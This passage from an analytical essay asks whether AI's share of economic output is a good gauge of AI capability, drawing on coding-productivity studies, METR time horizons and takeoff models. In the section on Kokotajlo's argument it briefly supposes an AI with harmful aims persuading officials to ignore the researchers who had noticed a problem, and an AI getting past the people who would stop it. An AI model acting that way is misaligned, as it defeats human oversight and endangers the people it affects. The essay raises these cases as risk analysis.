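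The index might also miss new ways of doing research. Epoch AI notes that future AI systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble today's human research, and so could skip many of the sixty tasks. For example, AI agents that share their notes directly don't need a memo summarising the results, so a low rating for memo-writing wouldn't prevent automation.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also suggests tracking other measures, including the capital share of research spending and how researchers spend their time. Outsiders could audit the capital share but, as in the wider economy, it could be high even if people designed every experiment that the chips run.

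### From code to finished software

All these software shares measure activity. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for review before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what followed, using the company's records of 802 developers.

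Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Some of the increase would probably have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of other developers there in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold, so a developer who would have produced 100 pull requests without AI produces 146 with it. AI wrote around 130 of the 146, but only 46, just under a third, would not exist without it.

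The study found little sign that developers had cheated by splitting up their work. The median pull request nearly doubled in length, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because developers chose when to adopt AI. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their figures as closer to an upper bound than an average.

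Checking the code became harder as the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before. This is some reassurance about sudden failures, but little evidence about whether the code will be hard to maintain in three years. None of these records measures what the added code achieved for customers.

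The company's spending provides another measure of the machine share. Its bill for Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, Claude Code made up about 5% of the combined cost of developer and tool in April, while AI writes 90% of the pull requests.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks AI's effect further along the production process. The study combined GitHub activity with AI-use records for more than 100,000 developers and matched each adopter with a similar developer from a year earlier. It estimated the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. The last column of the table is calculated from these estimates. If AI raises releases from 100 to 130, for example, then 30 of the 130, or 23%, would not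 exist without it.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools | Share that would not exist without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 94% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times | 64% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 23% |

The machine share of the same developers' work therefore ranges from 94% to 23%, depending on where one measures it. It may be even lower for software that people use. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall on four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in total use of new apps in the three months after launch.

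They attribute the pattern to weak links in the process. People still have to decide what to build, review changes and manage releases, and more code is a poor substitute for any of these. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25. At that value, if writing code were half the cost of a release, free and unlimited code would raise the number of releases by only 26%. Their data come mostly from public projects and exclude software that companies build for internal use, where the pattern could differ.

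AI research seems to have a similar gap between activity and results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint inside Anthropic. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that staff would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double. Experiments also need computing power, which doesn't increase when staff work faster.

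METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November 2026 that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI caused between half and all of the increase, then between a quarter and a half of current progress would disappear without AI. That is a very large effect, but well below the 80% figure for code. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agrees that AI is speeding up research but finds it hard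 to say exactly how much.

### Whether output is only late

One reply is that output will catch up. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a developer's output was about 12% higher when they first used AI, half as high again after three months, and double after nine. A study that ended early would have missed most of the gain. He and colleagues compare this with computers in the 1970s to 1990s, which brought gains only after firms had reorganised their work and people had learned new skills. Bottlenecks can also ease. The company got round its shortage of reviewers by giving much of the reviewing to AI, and better models may take over more of the steps between writing code and releasing it.

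Demirer and colleagues accept that a delay could explain the flat use of new apps, since people need time to find and adopt them. But the share of new apps that fail to reach even a modest audience has risen, which would also happen if easier coding mostly led people to build apps that few others want. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

If output rises months or years after AI writes the code, today's software releases don't show that AI will never add much to output. The share of code written by AI would still be no better as a measure of current output. Part of the gap between code and output may also be permanent, because when code costs almost nothing, people will write it for purposes of hardly any value, even after every firm has reorganised.

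## How closely the share follows general capability

AI can write most of a company's code while adding much less to what the company releases, so very capable AI could still produce only a small share of economic output. Checking how closely the share follows capability requires measures of capability that don't depend on sales or adoption.

### Two gauges of capability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-4 scores 126, and Claude 3 Opus, the best model almost a year later, scores only slightly higher. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. The best score among models that don't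 reason this way has risen by about 6 points a year.

A single number doesn't show that models are good at different things. GPT-6 Astra leads the index with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering, by 167 to 164.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, introduced a measure with more intuitive units, the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's success rate. If a model completes 90% of tasks that take people ten minutes, 50% of those that take two hours and 10% of those that take 24 hours, its horizon is two hours, even if the model finishes the two-hour tasks in five minutes.

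Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain (its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours). Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could establish its upper limit. METR now warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had already adopted a larger set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which changed the earlier estimates somewhat.

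Multiplying the horizon by ten doesn't always mean the same gain in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder for AI, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Most of the increase in horizon from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 falls within that range, so it was probably a smaller advance than it looks.

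A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do 12 hours of anybody's job. The tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, they come with complete instructions, and a program can grade the results. The people METR timed also knew as little about each project as a new recruit would, so an experienced colleague might have needed much less time. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are so unrealistic that the results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential growth in these areas, but from very different starting points, and expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

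### What moved between 2023 and 2026

| Gauge | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score | 126 (March 2023) | 166 (September 2026) |
| Longest METR horizon | 4 minutes (March 2023) | 12 hours (February 2026) |
| Best result on the Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| AI GDP as a share of American GDP | 0.15% (2023) | 0.8% (2025) |
| American work hours spent using generative AI | 4.1% (November 2024) | 5.7% (August 2025) |
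| American employment in jobs where machines do at least half the tasks | 15.1% (2025) | 20% (2026) |
| Capital share, American business outside farming | 45.5% (2024) | 47.0% (third quarter of 2026) |

Every measure in the table rose. The horizon grew about 180-fold, or anywhere from 75-fold to 990-fold given the uncertainty about Opus 4.6. AI GDP's share of the economy grew about fivefold from almost nothing. The capital share, the broadest of the economic gauges, rose by 1.5 percentage points, a change small enough that inflation, data revisions and profit margins could explain it.

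Of the economic figures, AI GDP comes closest to isolating AI, and it has three annual values. Their correlation with the best ECI score at the end of each year is 0.96. But their correlation with the calendar year is 0.98, so they would match almost anything that rises steadily. Even if AI GDP and ECI scores had no trend and were unrelated, three points would produce a correlation as strong as 0.96 about one time in five.

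The yearly changes in AI GDP and capability don't match very well. AI GDP grew by about 145% in both 2024 and 2025, while the best ECI score rose by 16 points in 2024 and 12 in 2025. If output follows capability with a delay of five years, for example, a series this short couldn't show it. Establishing any relation would take many more years of data, preferably including some in which capability stalled.

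### Automation without generality

History provides better evidence that the machine share can rise without machines becoming generally capable. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did most tasks in American business by 2000. No machine at that time could learn an unfamiliar job from a few sentences of instruction.

Davidson (2023) makes a similar observation about a longer period in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He thinks machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most of them worked in farming. The methods that achieved this came nowhere near automating the rest. He suggests that AI might take over a fifth of today's cognitive tasks in the same way, by exploiting its speed, huge memory and ability to work without sleep. If that took several decades, it might feel like ordinary progress.

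As with Nilsson's employment test, 200 special-purpose systems could produce the same share as one model that firms instruct in plain English. Statisticians could tell these cases apart only by recording how much extra engineering each new task required, and neither an income share nor a task share includes that information.

### Capability without much output

The opposite error, where the share falls as AI improves, is probably more important now. Suppose AI can do 40% of a country's paid work, measured by what employers used to pay people for it. Firms use AI for a quarter of that work and pay a twentieth of the old wage. AI then earns 40% × 25% × 5% of the old wage bill, or 0.5%. Next year a better model can do 80% of the work and costs a tenth as much. If firms still use AI for only a quarter of the work it can do, its earnings drop to 0.1% of the old wage bill, although its abilities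 have doubled by this measure.

In the task models, the last factor in the multiplication is the one that can keep an income share flat. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while AI GDP has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The two figures cover different periods and countries, but one would expect a gap like this if the price of the agents' work is falling.

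The middle factor depends on adoption. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the gains took months to build up even with an unlimited budget for AI tools. Firms that also need new equipment, clean data or a different division of labour will take longer. Regulation can keep the factor near zero permanently. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a forum post, suggests that governments might stop AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine, so that people could have very strong AI tools without becoming much richer. As a comment on Eli Dourado's essay *Heretical thoughts on AI* points out, such obstacles are a reason to expect less economic effect from AI, not slower improvement in AI itself.

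Some of AI's work goes into things that are not sold, such as preprints, and so has no price. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. National accounts value a public university's research at what it costs, mostly in salaries, so a theorem that AI helped to prove in a week adds no more to GDP than the researchers' pay for that week.

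### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Output may be a poor warning of danger if it lags far behind capability. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes this argument about world GDP, but most of it also applies to a machine share. "Takeoff" in the title means the period in which AI goes from modest importance to transforming the world. Kokotajlo argues that the important moment for safety is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.

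Faster economic growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI's abilities, but they might require different abilities, and each would follow after its own delay. Anyone who expects them to arrive together therefore has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should be similar. Kokotajlo compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fuel consumption from the planet's temperature, because both involve inferring a cause from a later effect.

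He lists several ways the danger could come first. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than millions of workers, and firms have to design products, build factories and overcome established competitors. But a political faction might need only one very clever system, and could afford to spend a million dollars a day running it. An AI with harmful aims might only have to persuade those in power to ignore the few researchers who had noticed a problem. Governments might also keep their best systems secret, and those systems would then add little to recorded sales.

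Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric*, a reader objects that growth was already accelerating, since world population growth had doubled from 0.09% to 0.18% a year by 1700. Kokotajlo also concedes there that GDP in the most advanced country would be a better gauge than world GDP, since growth should accelerate there first. Still, a rise of less than a tenth of a percentage point would have given people in Mexico in 1519 little warning of conquest.

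AI research is the most plausible place today for a gap between capability and the machine share of output. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before and saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next twelve months, although it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times. AI GDP values research at cost, so if a laboratory doubles the speed of its research on the same computers, the figure doesn't change until the laboratory sells something better.

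Kokotajlo doesn't claim that danger must come first. He also describes a case in which people build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI gets past the few people who would stop it, but it is far too expensive to replace accountants, and the economy then speeds up gradually over several years. An observer who judged the takeoff by growth would call it slow, although the important part was over before growth changed.

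### Would useful work come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects progress to be more continuous. Kokotajlo describes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff as whether world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. If AI improves gradually, companies should find profitable uses for weaker systems long before anyone builds a decisive one.

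Events up to 2026 fit this view in one respect, since AI companies sell services worth many billions of dollars and no AI system has taken over a country. But American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, far below 19%, so Christiano's test has not really begun. Its result would also come late, because output must double within a year before anyone can check what preceded that doubling.

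AI can be useful in more ways than it can be dangerous, so one might expect faster growth to come before danger. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth might require automating roughly 30% of human tasks, and that AI able to do that much might already have a dangerous combination of skills. Davidson is more reassuring. He expects AI to be able to do at least 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. Both numbers are guesses, and they conflict less than they seem to because Davidson's is about what AI could do. AI able to do 60% of tasks might be doing only 5% of them when it became dangerous.

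Davidson estimated a roughly 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy at that moment. Worldwide AI sales in 2025 were about $206 billion on Bontadini and colleagues' broadest count. Sales are an imperfect measure of economic impact, but if they grew 2.4-fold a year, as AI GDP has, they would reach $3 trillion in about three years. A dangerous system that appeared before then would be the sort of case Kokotajlo had in mind.

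### Would benchmarks do better?

Benchmarks can mislead in the other direction by missing failures that appear in deployment. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At OpenAI, the length of research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied.

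METR's latest tests include some of this messier work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check each answer, but it is much harder to train a model this way to judge which experiment is worth running.

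All this is a strong reason to study AI at work, but a weaker one to rely on the machine share of output. If a hospital gets nothing from AI, its accounts look the same whether the model failed, the hospital never tried it, or a regulator forbade it. Naam's comparison is informative because the records show which tasks people gave the AI and whether it succeeded.

Defenders of economic measures can also argue that they are harder to game than tests, since training on test questions doesn't make a client pay for a bad report. This is true of individual purchases but less true of totals, which can include the higher prices companies charge for older software with AI features added.

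The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR has tried to combine the two approaches. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which spending on AI and spending on people produce the same improvement. Below that budget, AI produces more. METR tested this on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

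This measure is harder to fake than a test score, but like the economic gauges, it can rise even when AI hasn't improved. Suppose an agent finds a 1% gain for $500 and then gets stuck. If the same gain would cost $2,500 from human researchers, the agent's horizon is $2,500. If the researchers' pay doubled, the same agent's horizon would rise to nearly $5,000.

Kokotajlo prefers the stock market value of leading AI companies to GDP as a measure of AI progress, because investors price in profits they expect later. That removes some of the lag, but it also means the measure would rise sharply during a bubble.

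### Davidson's model of takeoff

A few models explicitly link capability to the machine share. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Davidson defines artificial general intelligence as AI that could readily perform 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a professional. He measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of these tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that could readily do all of them.

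In the model, what AI can do depends on "effective compute", the computing used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Better chips, better algorithms and more spending all raise it. As it rises, AI can do more tasks, including tasks in AI research, which speeds up further improvement. Davidson's best guess is that going from 20% to 100% requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. That would take nearly six years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, or two years if it grew a hundredfold a year, as he thinks it could. He gives even odds that it will take less than three years.

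The factor of 10,000 is the weak point. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a chimpanzee probably couldn't do even 20% of our tasks. Training a model three times as large takes about ten times as much computing, so by this analogy the factor might be only ten. But language models seem likely to need 10,000 times as much training to master some benchmarks as others, and tasks across the whole economy vary more than a set of benchmarks does. Davidson admits that his probabilities are "not robust".

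He forecasts what AI could do separately from what it will actually do. If people keep AI's aims in line with their own, he expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years, but he expects the share it actually does to take about ten years to rise from 20% to over 95%. Adoption would be slower because workers will resist, technologies usually spread slowly, and people will be wary of letting machines make important decisions. If both shares started at 20% on the same day and rose in a straight line, AI would be able to do every cognitive task after three years but would be doing only about 43% of them.

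In one place, though, Davidson infers capability from money. AI's economic impact in 2023 was below $100 billion a year, and he takes this to suggest that AI couldn't readily automate even 1% of tasks. Elsewhere he equates $3 trillion a year with about 6% of cognitive tasks. At that rate, the $206 billion of sales in 2025 would correspond to 0.4% of cognitive tasks. The best agents now complete 15.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Those projects are a narrow sample, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on the conversion, as does Davidson's expectation of long delays.

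### GATE's automation curve

Epoch AI's *GATE* builds on Davidson's approach and adds a full model of investment and growth. Its link from effective compute, C, to the share of tasks that AI can do, f, is a single formula:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

Here f₀ is the share at the start, T is the effective compute that would automate everything, and C₀ is the level at which new automation begins. Below C₀ the share stays at f₀. The formula counts extra computing that a system uses while it works, as well as the computing that trained it. With the default settings, measured in computing operations, it gives these results:

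| Effective compute | Share of tasks AI can do |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 (the largest training run at the start of 2025) | 10% |
| 10^30.5 | 10% |
| 10^32.5 | 40% |
| 10^34.5 | 70% |
| 10^36.5 | 100% |

The first step multiplies effective compute by about 60,000, and the share doesn't move. After that, each tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points. If the real economy worked like this, the share could stay flat through a great deal of progress, then rise steeply without any change in the pace of research.

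The curve itself comes from assumption. Epoch AI takes T from an earlier estimate by Ajeya Cotra, which reasons from the human brain and evolution, and allows it to be anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41. It describes its evidence for the distance between C₀ and T as weak. Other parts of the model have firmer support:

| Link | Basis |
|---|---|
| From spending to computing power | Prices and performance of chips |
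| From research to better algorithms | Past progress in a few areas, such as computer chess and image recognition |
| From effective compute to the share of tasks | Assumed curve |
| Starting share of tasks | Inferred from spending on computing |
| From tasks to output | Published estimates of σ for whole economies |

Epoch AI's model, GATE, starts with 10% of tasks automated. By the 2000s, computing took about 0.1% of world output, and Epoch AI calculated that 10% of tasks would have to be automated to produce that spending in GATE, with a σ of about 0.6. It also used Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of how far machines had displaced workers, which comes partly from labour shares. GATE therefore can't provide independent evidence that income shares track automation, because Epoch AI used income shares to help set the model's starting level of automation.

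GATE also ranks all tasks on a single scale from easy to hard, so it can't represent a system that excels at mathematics but struggles to climb stairs. Effective compute counts a technique that makes AI cheaper the same way as a discovery that lets it do something new, though only the discovery makes AI more general. Epoch AI acknowledges both simplifications.

### Forecasts that use economic thresholds

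Forecasters often define the arrival of advanced AI by its effect on growth. Cotra calls AI transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, which means roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. Her definition assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable, so it concerns potential more than recorded output. David Roodman's model extrapolates the history of world output. Its median path reaches infinity in 2047, and Kokotajlo calculates from this that transformative AI would arrive around 2037. That calculation doesn't depend on what AI can do, and Roodman would probably agree that it isn't a forecast of AI.

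The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now leads, relies more on capability. Witkin reports that it has called METR's horizon the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Naam's figures from OpenAI give reason for caution about that choice, since the project's *AI 2027* scenario also overestimated how quickly AI would improve at real research tasks.

People have also used growth to argue that advanced AI can't be close. Kokotajlo reports hearing that anyone who gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 should have given nearly the same chance of world output growing 8% a year by 2025. Actual growth was far lower. How much this should change a forecast depends on the delay the forecaster expects between capability and output. Suppose she started at 50% and thought such growth couldn't happen without AI. If she was 90% sure that AI on course for 2032 would have produced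 8% growth by 2025, her estimate should now be about 9%. If she gave that only a 20% chance, her estimate should be about 44%.
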